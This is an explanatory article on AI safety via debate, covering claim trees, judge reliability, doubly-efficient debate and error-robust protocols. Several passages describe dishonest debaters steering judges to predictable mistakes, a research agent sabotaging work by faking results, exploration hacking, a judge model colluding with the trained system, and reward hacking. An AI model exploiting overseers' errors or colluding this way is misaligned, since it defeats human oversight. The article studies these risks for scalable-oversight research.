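# Single-step verifiability in AI safety via debate

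## How does debate reduce a large question to one small claim?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems whose work people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so debate is a zero-sum game, like chess and Go. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that systems trained to win these debates would learn to tell the truth, even on questions far beyond the judge's ability.

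Developers train AI models by having people rate their answers and reinforcing whatever earns a high rating. This works as long as the rater can tell good work from bad. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and can judge others they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. Irving and colleagues had harder tasks in mind, where the answer looks fine but has a flaw too subtle for the rater to find. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Their ratings reward code that looks right, whether or not it runs. Researchers call the problem of rewarding the right behaviour in these cases *scalable oversight*.

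Mathematicians faced a version of this problem in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts that claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against the release, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argued that human attention is too scarce to sort the sound results from the rest. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) described AI papers that were "almost impenetrable to human minds". It also reported that OpenAI was holding back a 1,147-page proof about the foundations of Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, until a committee of five physicists felt convinced of it. Software can check a proof once someone has translated it into formal code, but a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the checked code for an earlier OpenAI proof did not match the accompanying paper.

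In 2018, Irving and colleagues imagined almost the same case, in which a proof is thousands of pages long and belongs to a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. They suggested having a second, equally capable system look for the mistake.

### The game

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater aims only to raise its own chance of winning.

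Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge starts to prefer it. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect a further statement to change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence does not end it, because the judge may feel sure after any of these turns and be wrong. Alice also may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and a debater who abandons a line of argument has lost.

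Training repeats the game many times, ideally between two copies of the same model, so that neither outclasses the other. Because human time is scarce, another model can learn to predict human verdicts and replace the judge in most rounds. After training, a user can take a debater's first answer and skip the argument. The rules let both debaters give the same answer, so neither has to lie. In their experiments, though, Irving and colleagues assigned the sides in advance. The names for those sides are useful in general: the *honest debater* defends the true or better answer, and the *dishonest debater* defends the false or worse one.

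The method in "AI safety via debate" depends on the paper's central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible and looking for details the other has missed. The paper offers no proof of the claim. According to the paper, it is an empirical question whether the claim holds in any particular setting and whether training would find the truthful strategy.

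"AI safety via debate" bases its hope for honest debate on the idea that a lie usually needs more lies to support it. The paper describes a website where people could play a version of the game with photographs that the debaters could see but the judge could not. Each debater may reveal a single pixel, which cannot be faked. Suppose Alice says truthfully that the picture shows a cat, and that the middle of a certain small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, cannot admit that there is an eye there, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing explanations until the two disagree about one pixel, which Alice reveals. The honest player usually won in informal games, but this is weak evidence because the paper gives no counts. A more formal trial, with images of handwritten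 digits and a program as judge, also favored the honest player.

The *truth advantage* is the extent to which honest debaters win more often than equally skilled dishonest ones. If each side wins half the time, there is no truth advantage, and training a model to win does not push it towards honesty.

### One path for the whole tree

A large argument has the structure of a tree, called a *claim tree*, in which a main claim rests on subclaims, and these rest on subclaims of their own. A claim at the end of a branch is a *leaf claim*, which the judge must settle without further argument. In the holiday debate, a leaf claim might be that the passport office handles expedited applications within two weeks.

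If every claim rests on two subclaims, a tree twenty levels deep has 2^20 leaf claims, a little over a million, which is more than any judge will read. A debate follows only one path down the tree, so it reaches a single leaf after twenty choices.

One leaf can give the judge evidence about a million others because an opponent looking for a fault chose it. If Alice defends a main claim that depends on every one of its subclaims, and Bob wins by showing the judge a false leaf, then at each fork Bob picks the subclaim he believes to be false. If he ends at a true leaf, the judge has learned that a capable opponent with every incentive to find a fault could not find one. Beth Barnes, a researcher who tested debate rules on human players, described the process similarly on the podcast AXRP, and said that if the final leaf is sound, the judge can be confident about the whole tree. A random spot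 check would not justify that confidence, because if one leaf in a million were false, the check would almost always miss it.

In Go, similarly, a beginner cannot evaluate a professional's opening move because its merit depends on an enormous number of possible continuations. But the beginner can count the score of a finished game, and one such game between two strong players is evidence about the opening.

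This works only if both players are strong. If Alice is much better than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute, and a transcript in which Bob misses the obvious objection shows only that Bob is weak. The rules must also let Bob refute just one of Alice's points, however many she makes. Most human debates lack this rule. In a debating competition, for example, a team loses marks for every point it leaves unanswered. If Bob had to answer every point, the debate would have to cover the full tree again.

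A debate over the enormous proof might narrow like this. Alice says that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. By calling it the *first* mistake, she accepts everything before it, so she cannot switch to another fault if this claim fails. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about one inference, which may contain terms the judge has never met. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and they asked whether people are good at checking logical statements full of words they do not understand.

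### Counting primes by halving

The clearest worked example is counting the primes in a large range. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Checking whether one number is prime is fairly quick, but counting all the primes in the range is not. Irving and colleagues describe a debate that reduces the large task to the small one by repeatedly halving the range.

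Alice and Bob are debating how many primes lie between 81 and 96, a range small enough to check by hand. There are two, 83 and 89, but Alice claims there are three. She must then split the range into halves and give a count for each, and the two counts must add up to her total. Since her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong. Bob says which one, Alice splits that half the same way, and they repeat this until only one number remains.

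| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81–96 | 3 | 2 | 81–88: 1; 89–96: 2 | 89–96 |
| 89–96 | 2 | 1 | 89–92: 2; 93–96: 0 | 89–92 |
| 89–92 | 2 | 1 | 89–90: 1; 91–92: 1 | 91–92 |
| 91–92 | 1 | 0 | 91: 1; 92: 0 | 91 |

Alice has now committed to the claim that 91 is prime. The judge tests it, finds that 91 is 7 times 13, and awards the debate to Bob. The judge did only four small additions and one primality test.

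Alice could have put the extra prime in a different range, but however she splits a false total, at least one half must have a false count, and the error eventually comes down to a single number. If she had said two at the start, she could have given true counts in every round and left Bob nothing false to challenge, so her best opening move is to tell the truth. Bob also needs some skill in choosing which half to challenge. If he had chosen 81–88 in the first round, where Alice's count was correct, she could have answered truthfully from then on and won with a false total.

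Each round halves the range, so the number of rounds grows much more slowly than the range itself. A range of 16 numbers takes four rounds, and the range up to 2^100, a 31-digit number, takes 100. Counting the primes in that larger range exactly would take about 2^50 steps, or a quadrillion, with the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite. At the end of the debate, the judge would still only have to check whether one number is prime.

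The same method works on any long computation in which each step determines the next. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

### The comparison with PSPACE

Irving and colleagues used a comparison from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to show how far this reduction extends. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and returns "true" or "false". H must be quick, which is usually formalized as running in polynomial time: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.

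Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a powerful system proposes a solution x to a question q, and H only has to check it, the class becomes NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Now add an opponent. Alice offers x, Bob replies with y, and Alice wins if some x survives every possible reply, which in symbols is

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems these formulas can express make up PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE includes prime counting and perfect play at Go with a limit on the number of turns. "AI safety via debate" (2018) proves that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which perfect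 play, in a debate of polynomial length, gives the right answer. A judge capable only of quick checks could therefore get correct answers to questions whose full working would take exponentially long.

Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likewise calls it a promising one. The analogy idealises both the debaters and the judge. It gives the debaters unlimited computing power, which an honest debater may need because perfect play can take an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) reduced the honest debater's work to a polynomial number of steps, in theorems that treat human judgment as a black box, or *human oracle*. But in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) still considered it unclear whether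 debate works when debaters have realistic limits.

The judge in the theorem is slower than the debaters but never wrong. A correct primality test, for example, always returns the right answer for 91, no matter who is arguing or how well, whereas a human judge might not.

### The claim at the end

This idealisation extends to real judges under the assumption of *single-step verifiability*, which is that the judge decides any leaf claim correctly, or with a small enough error. The judge does not have to find the flaw, know which branch to follow, or understand the full argument. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described a trial debate about quantum computing with a judge from outside the field. He said the judge has to follow the steps until they reach "some ground fact that they can just look up or check".

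Debate assumes that people can correctly judge the small claim that remains. The method's inventors acknowledged in OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, that people might judge badly, through bias or lack of ability, even after the debaters had narrowed the dispute to its simplest facts. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues still listed "good human input" among the assumptions a developer would have to make. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* ranks debate "among the most promising candidates" for scalable oversight, but calls every existing version insufficient in some way. Researchers were still using debate in 2026, training models with it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* and testing it on human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

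If the judge tries dividing 91 by 2, 3 and 5, finds no divisor, and declares it prime, Alice wins with a false total, even though Bob, the honest debater, found the false half in every round. This mistake can be fixed, because everyone agrees on what a prime is and a more careful judge would have tried 7. Other debates may end on a claim about whether a summary is fair, what someone said in an unrecorded meeting, or whether a policy will work. If nobody can say what the right verdict on such a claim would be, it is unclear what happens to the honest debater.

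## Why does the honest side's advantage rest on that claim?

The argument for honesty uses backward induction, starting at the bottom of the claim tree and working upwards. If the judge decides every leaf claim correctly, the honest debater wins any dispute over a claim one level above the leaves. When Alice asserts a false claim at that level, at least one of the subclaims she offers in support must also be false, because true subclaims would make the claim true. Bob points to the false one, the judge rejects it, and Bob wins. When her claim is true, Alice can offer true subclaims, so the judge accepts whichever one Bob challenges and Alice wins.

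The same reasoning works one level higher. A false claim there must have a false subclaim, and Bob knows he will win once the debate reaches it. Repeating this reasoning at each level up to the main claim shows that the honest debater wins there too.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove this formally in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. They use an *aggregator*, a rule that combines the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim above them, such as "the claim is true if all its subclaims are true". The debaters agree on the rule in advance, and it must give the right answer whenever all its inputs are right. Alice's answers to the subclaims must combine into the answer she has already given for the claim above. If that answer is wrong, at least one of her answers to the subclaims must be wrong too, and the same holds at each level down to a leaf, as it did with the primes.

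The induction also needs an honest debater, Bob, who can tell which subclaim is false. But this skill only lets Bob choose which question the judge will face. If the judge decided that question by tossing a coin, each side would win half the time, no matter how reliably Bob found the false subclaim.

### One wrong verdict

Suppose Alice claims that a new clinic can open on Monday because the building and the staff are ready, and she supports each of these two subclaims with two leaf claims. A claim in the tree is true only if all of its subclaims are true. The doctor's licence has expired, but the judge misreads the date on it.

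| Level | Claim | Is it true? | Result of the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The clinic can open on Monday | No | Yes |
| Subclaim | The building is ready | Yes | Yes |
| Subclaim | The staff are ready | No | Yes |
| Leaf | The wiring passed inspection | Yes | Yes |
| Leaf | The water supply passed inspection | Yes | Yes |
| Leaf | Two nurses are on Monday's rota | Yes | Yes |
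| Leaf | The doctor's licence is valid on Monday | No | Yes |

Bob challenges the claim about the staff, then the claim about the licence, and loses even though he makes no mistakes. The judge would have been right about the other three leaves, but the debate never reaches them.

A wrong verdict can also defeat a true claim. Suppose the licence is valid and the clinic can open, but the judge would wrongly reject the wiring certificate because the form looks unfamiliar. Bob, now the dishonest debater, can win just by steering the debate to the certificate, even though Alice tells the truth throughout. Judging one leaf could settle the whole tree because a capable opponent had chosen that leaf, but an opponent who can predict the judge's mistakes can choose a leaf the judge will get wrong. How much this matters depends on how often the judge errs and on which claims.

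In training, the model also learns from these verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that, for some problems, a learner with a reliable judge needs to make only *d* mistakes, but *k* misjudged debates can force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*.

Some claims can survive more faulty subclaims than the clinic's can. Li and colleagues describe a claim that counts as true if most published papers on it are correct and support it. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers meet this standard, one bad paper among the 50 overturns her conclusion. If she says 66, at least 17 of those must be bad before she loses her majority. Li and colleagues' rules favour the larger margin, because Bob wins outright if he shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few subclaims.

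A margin gives some protection from an occasional wrong verdict. Suppose 66 papers support the claim, but the judge would wrongly reject one of them. If Alice lists all 66, Bob can challenge that paper and win. If she foresees the mistake, she can leave the paper off her list and still win with 65. Her conclusion is then right, but she has to misdescribe one paper to defend it. If the judge misreads most of the papers for the same reason, the margin doesn't help.

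### A constant number of human judgments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate to get as much as possible from very few verdicts. One of their examples is a model that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Experts cannot read every draft in full to provide training feedback, but they could read a few sentences if something reliably picked out the right ones.

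Two debaters, called *provers* A and B, argue before a *verifier*, who decides the winner. All three can consult the human oracle, which answers one small yes-or-no question at a time. They also share a set of instructions that would settle the main question if someone carried them out in full. Some steps are mechanical, while others require a human judgment, such as whether a clause is ambiguous. Prover A claims that the instructions lead to the answer "yes", and B disputes this.

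In the simplest version, A writes out the result of every step. B names one step as wrong, along with the earlier results it depends on. The verifier reads only those parts and checks the step, consulting the oracle when the step needs a human judgment. If the answer is "yes", A can write an accurate record, and B has no mistake to point to. If the answer is not "yes", any record that ends in "yes" must contain a wrong step, and B can find it by carrying out the instructions.

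If the instructions take *T* steps, each honest prover needs time proportional to about *T* log *T*, which is little more than doing the work once. The number of questions for the human does not grow with *T*. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest prover and the verifier. The guarantee holds even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

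Complexity theorists already knew how a fast verifier could check the work of a single untrusted prover, but their methods need access to the exact procedure that defines a correct answer. When that procedure involves human judgment, the verifier can ask a person questions but cannot inspect how the person produces the answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main single-prover theorems fail once a computation consults a black box of this kind. Adding a competing prover makes efficient checking possible again.

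People also disagree with one another, so a second theorem lets the oracle answer at random, with some fixed probability of "yes" for each question. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and the instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. A excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If B objects, the verifier asks human raters whether the study is flawed, and A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters.

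This version requires that small changes in people's answers have little effect on the final result. If the probability of "yes" shifts by at most some small amount on every question, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgments then grows with *K*², and the honest prover wins at least three debates in five, a rate that repetition can improve. Even with *K* equal to 1, the constants in the published proof would require about 20 million human answers to the disputed question.

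Both theorems require that the debaters be able to lay out their reasoning so that people could check it, given enough time and care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation. The protocol saves people from doing nearly all of that checking, but it doesn't help with a step they would misjudge even with that time and care.

Reducing human effort can also leave the debaters with too much work. Li and colleagues note that under doubly-efficient debate, one oracle question would be enough for their claim trees, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree. A tree with ten levels and ten subclaims under each claim has ten billion leaves.

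### The oracle is right by definition

In the theorems, the oracle's answer is correct by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write of their contract example that "correctness is defined by human judgement". Li and colleagues likewise define the right answer at a leaf as whatever the oracle replies. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which deals with arguments that neither debater can untangle, uses the same kind of oracle.

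Suppose the judge who mistook 91 for a prime were the oracle. Under the theory, 91 would then count as prime, Alice's total of three would be correct, and Bob would be the dishonest debater. The proof would still hold, because it establishes only that the winning answer agrees with the oracle. Single-step verifiability is the further assumption that the oracle's judgments match the facts.

The same definition also applies in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that a prover's query to the oracle represents a model predicting what a person would say. Only the verifier's questions go to real people. The model is rewarded for matching people's answers, so if it learns to predict them well, it will also learn to predict their mistakes.

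This may be close to what the developer wants for a contract, since a contract means roughly what competent readers take it to mean. It is not what the developer wants for a flaw in a caffeine study, because three quarters of raters may see a flaw in a sound study, and A's estimate would still count as accurate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible "in many ways". Their random oracle accounts for people whose answers vary, but they leave open whether debate could still work if the oracle were simply wrong about some questions.

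### The other assumptions

Buhl and colleagues show what else a developer would have to assume. They sketch a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The developer trains it through debate and has to defend four claims:

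- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
- At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers only rarely.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low after the company starts using the system.
- The setting is one in which a few errors cannot cause a disaster.

Because nobody can check the system's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare them with the answers of an imaginary process, M, that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every leaf of the resulting tree. M would take far too long to run, and debate is supposed to reach the same answers by following one path. The developer then has to show that debate matches M, or comes very close, and that M is usually right. Single-step verifiability is part of the second claim.

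Obfuscated arguments can make debate's outcome differ from M's, because a debater may win with a flawed argument that its opponent cannot refute in time. Bad judging can make M itself wrong. If the judges make the same mistake on every leaf of a certain kind, asking about every leaf will repeat the mistake, and a debate protocol that copies M perfectly will copy it too.

Better training does not solve this either. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the debaters are not exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward. But they warn that more exploration won't necessarily improve the outcome if the reward is a bad guide. If the judge is unreliable, debaters that explore thoroughly could find ways to exploit its mistakes.

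Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so they ask for limits on *systematic error*, meaning mistakes a judge makes repeatedly on the same kind of question. Because a model would stand in for the human judges most of the time, they need one limit on how far the humans' judgments systematically differ from the truth and another on how far the model's judgments systematically differ from the humans'. A judge model might deliberately misrepresent human opinion, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained.

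A developer could test the human judges with trial debates in mathematics, where the right answers are known, but judges who do well there may do worse in other fields. In those fields, the developer could look for familiar biases but might miss unfamiliar ones. It is also unclear how small the error has to be. Buhl and colleagues make the task easier by leaving out questions that involve value judgments, and they suggest letting debaters block claims that people tend to get wrong. They still expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

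### Could debate do without the tree?

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that debate may not need claim trees. *Factored cognition* is the idea that people can answer a hard question by breaking it into small ones. In the weak form that matters for debate, every correct answer has a tree of claims in which a person could check each leaf and each step. Demski doubts this and proposes assuming instead that if a proposal is bad, someone can explain why to a person.

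He calls such an explanation a *defeater*. Since a clever system could also invent a convincing objection to a good proposal, he adds that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own. The judge may be fooled at first, as long as a good explanation can correct the mistake.

In his example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that does not allow pets, and recommends doughnuts for the office instead. The first replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts, and the second AI concedes.

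The judge scores each reply as it arrives. A debater gains one point for a convincing defeater and loses two when the other side defeats its argument. This departs from the zero-sum rule. Demski chose it so that a beaten debater would rather concede than lie and hope to have the last word. He later admitted in a note that he had not given much of an argument for this scoring.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the defeaters themselves form a tree. Applied to the kitten, it would contain questions like these:

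- What is the best objection to buying the kitten? The person may have to move.
- Does that objection defeat the proposal? Yes, if it stands.
- What is the best reply to the objection? Sally would take the kitten.
- Does that reply defeat the objection? Yes.

The debaters find the objections and replies. The judge can assume these are the best available, because a skilled opponent would have used a better one. But each question of the form "Does B defeat A?" is a leaf that the judge still has to answer.

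Shah had also hoped to prove that Demski's assumption implies weak factored cognition. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If it was fish, then "fish" is the correct answer, but no argument could establish it, so it has no tree. Shah eventually conceded that the implication does not hold. Debate can therefore weed out bad arguments even if it cannot find every truth, and Demski is right that this is a more modest aim.

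The honest side's advantage still depends on the judge's answers to the small questions. Demski's argument requires less of the judge than the original induction, since a verdict can be wrong until someone explains the mistake. But once corrected, the judge has to stay with the right answer. Shah pointed out that if every honest argument has a convincing dishonest reply, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, and the result may depend on who speaks last. Demski agreed that sufficiently clever players would then have no way to distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one.

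In one example, a judge approves any travel route that an AI calls "peaceful", without checking the distances. An honest opponent can say that the distances do not add up, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) says that exposing a flaw is useful "only if the judge recognizes it as such".

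## How reliable must the judge be?

The judge who tried dividing only by 2, 3 and 5 and called 91 prime would be right about the other 15 numbers from 81 to 96. That judge would average 94% on a quiz of random numbers from this range, yet Alice could win every debate over the range by placing her extra prime at 91.

The debaters decide which claims the judge faces, so the judge's average accuracy cannot provide the limit on systematic error that Buhl and colleagues left open.

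### The leaf the opponent picks

In a simple example, Alice makes a true claim that depends on all of its 20 leaf claims, and all 20 are true. The judge has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each leaf, independently of the others. The judge would get a randomly chosen leaf wrong 5% of the time, but Bob, who is dishonest here, can pick any leaf, so he wins if the judge would reject even one of the 20. The probability that the judge would get all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so Bob has a winning leaf in about 64% of cases.

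A judge who errs on only 1% of leaves is hardly better off if the tree has 100 of them.

| Leaves in the tree | Judge's error rate per leaf | Chance that Bob has a winning leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 100 | 5% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 5% |

For a tree with a million leaves, holding Bob to 5% would take a judge who errs about once in 20 million claims.

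Bob also has to know the judge's mistakes in advance. If he can recognise only half of them, his chance in the first row falls from 64% to about 40%. Real mistakes also cluster, because a judge who misreads one licence date will probably misread others. Some trees would therefore contain several weak leaves and many would contain none. This protects an honest Alice whose argument happens not to involve licences, but a dishonest Alice can build her argument around a licence, just as she placed her extra prime at 91.

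Momentary lapses are less dangerous. If the judge errs on 5% of claims through inattention, Bob cannot predict which ones, so his chance of success is 5% whichever leaf he picks.

Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. If three people each err independently on 5% of leaves, the majority errs on about 0.7%, and Bob's chance of finding a winning leaf among 20 drops from 64% to about 14%. With five people, his chance drops to about 2%. But voting doesn't correct errors that most of the judges share. For example, three judges who all stop dividing at 5 will all call 91 prime, although it is 7 × 13.

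The mistake that worried Irving and colleagues most was *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. People share many beliefs, so a vote among judges may not remove this bias. They also proposed training judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and finding out which questions people cannot judge confidently. They reasoned from the PSPACE theorem that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' abilities would limit debate, but they did not know whether people are above that threshold.

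*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a threshold of this sort for AI judges working on code, logic and mathematics. It compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer with no opponent. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. That level refers to general ability and doesn't translate into an error rate for single claims.

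Training gives a debater an incentive to find the judge's weak spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a similar effect on mathematics problems with known answers. When a single model trained on an AI judge's ratings, the ratings kept rising, but the model's true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate could mitigate this, which suggests that an opponent can expose some of the judge's mistakes as well as exploit them.

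### Four or six pixels

In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, an opponent did both. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of digits. Their judge was a neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image, all from the pen stroke. They trained it on randomly chosen pixels and then kept it fixed. On its own, it named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four random pixels and 59.4% of the time from six.

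In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits better fit the revealed pixels. The players could not fake a pixel, so the liar had to mislead the judge with real ones.

A search program, not a trained model, chose each player's moves. Before each move it simulated 10,000 continuations, consulting the actual judge as it did so. The liar was therefore about as well placed to find the judge's weaknesses as any opponent could be. It could also try all nine wrong digits on every image, and Irving and colleagues gave it the win if any of them worked.

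| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest wins, liar may change its answer | Honest wins, liar must commit to its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The liar did much better when it did not have to name its digit in advance, because it could steer the judge towards whichever wrong digit the pixels came to resemble. Players also did better when they moved second. With six pixels and a liar that had named its digit in advance, the honest player won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

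Here, the judge's average accuracy instead understated how well it would judge debates. A judge that was right 59% of the time decided 89% of the debates correctly, because the honest player could also choose which pixels the judge saw, and it chose the most informative ones.

When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were scattered across the digits, but in the debates the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues traced this to the rule that players could reveal only pixels from the pen stroke. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules did not allow the player to show the judge that evidence.

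The experiment could not test what happens when the judge is wrong about a basic fact, because the judge never had to decide whether a pixel was there, though it could misread a pattern of pixels. In a debate in words, "there is ink at this point" would be a leaf claim that the judge could get wrong.

### When the debaters almost agree

A dishonest debater can grant that every step of a long argument is very probably right and still argue that the small doubts add up.

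Barnes and Christiano encountered this tactic in 2020, when they had people debate physics problems (*Debate update*). To see how hard the honest debater's task was, they drew some honest arguments as trees of claims. With less than half of the tree expanded, they already had around 30 claims. At the leaf where the debaters disagreed most, the honest debater was about 100% confident in the step and the dishonest one 96%.

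In an argument that needs 30 independent steps, a small change in how likely each step is to be right makes a large difference to the conclusion. If each step is 96% likely to be right, the whole argument has about a 29% chance of being right, compared with about 97% if each step is 99.9% likely. The judge sees only one step and has to decide which debater's estimate is better. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, a judge who is 97% sure of a true step is closer to the dishonest debater's estimate.

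Barnes and Christiano concluded that the judge often needs to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater at a leaf, which they called "probably unreasonable". They got the figure by inspecting a few trees, not by measuring judges, so it describes the confidence those arguments require. A low error rate doesn't guarantee that confidence, since a judge could correctly call every true step true and still side with the dishonest debater because 96% confidence seemed reasonable.

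For a problem about icebergs, they thought the honest side would probably lose if the debate ended at one particular leaf of their tree, because they had not considered carefully enough which Wikipedia quotations would support that claim. The honest debater would have to restructure that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg. Its leaves had to be both true and provable to this judge.

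### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

If the judge can't be perfect, the rules of debate might allow for mistakes. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tried to design a protocol that stays safe as long as people don't make too many mistakes, even if nobody knows where those mistakes are.

He starts from an assumption about H, the human oracle. Let μ be a distribution over questions, which says how often each question comes up. People give the wrong answer on at most a fraction ε of them:

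Pr[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε, when x is a question drawn from μ.

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may pick a set of questions, making up at most a fraction ε of μ, on which he rejects the human answer. Whenever one of these questions comes up in the debate, he can replace the answer with anything he likes.

Letting Bob overrule the judge helps when Alice's statement is false, because an honest Bob can pick exactly the questions that people get wrong and put in the right answers. Alice then faces what amounts to a perfect judge, and she loses. The risk is that Bob may lie. If Alice's statement is true, a dishonest Bob can replace right answers with wrong ones, so she wins only if her argument survives whichever set of questions he picks. Irving calls such an argument robust to an ε-fraction of errors. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can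 win if and only if she has such an argument.

The claim that most of 99 papers support a conclusion shows what robustness requires. Suppose the verdicts on those papers are the only questions in μ and count equally, and ε is 10%. Bob may then overwrite nine verdicts. If 66 papers support the conclusion, Alice still has 57 and keeps her majority. If only 55 do, she is left with 46 and loses, even though her claim is true. She needs at least 59 supporting papers to withstand nine changes. The argument about the clinic has no margin for overwritten verdicts.

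The protocol therefore protects against false claims by giving up on true ones that rest on fragile support, such as a long mathematical proof in which every step matters.

### Which questions count?

The guarantee depends on μ. Irving considers two candidates for μ: the natural distribution, which covers the questions people normally receive, and the induced distribution, which covers the questions trained debaters end up asking them. He expects the two to be very different.

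Suppose a human judge answers 99% of ordinary questions correctly. The other 1% might include every number that looks prime but isn't. Debaters that have learned this may ask about little else, and the judge would then be wrong in almost every debate.

Measuring errors on the debaters' own questions would remove this mismatch. Developers can always see those questions by watching the trained debaters, even if they don't know the natural distribution. But assuming that people rarely err on the debaters' questions is a much stronger assumption, since further training can push the debaters towards questions people still get wrong.

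Bob also cannot write down his set, because it covers every question that might arise. Irving proposed saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the main question is known. During the debate, Cliff says whether he rejects the human answer to a given question, and the developer resets him after each reply so that his replies cannot depend on earlier questions. Asking him about a sample of questions from μ shows whether he rejects too many. However, Cliff has to work out in advance which answers he will need to reject, which could be very hard. Irving thought it might be possible to build up the set gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he did not know how, because the same question can come up in different branches.

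### How would anyone measure ε?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI alignment, asked in the comments on Irving's post how anyone would choose ε. Irving had wanted an assumption that experiments could verify. But for many of the questions developers would want people to answer, there is no source of true answers to check the responses against.

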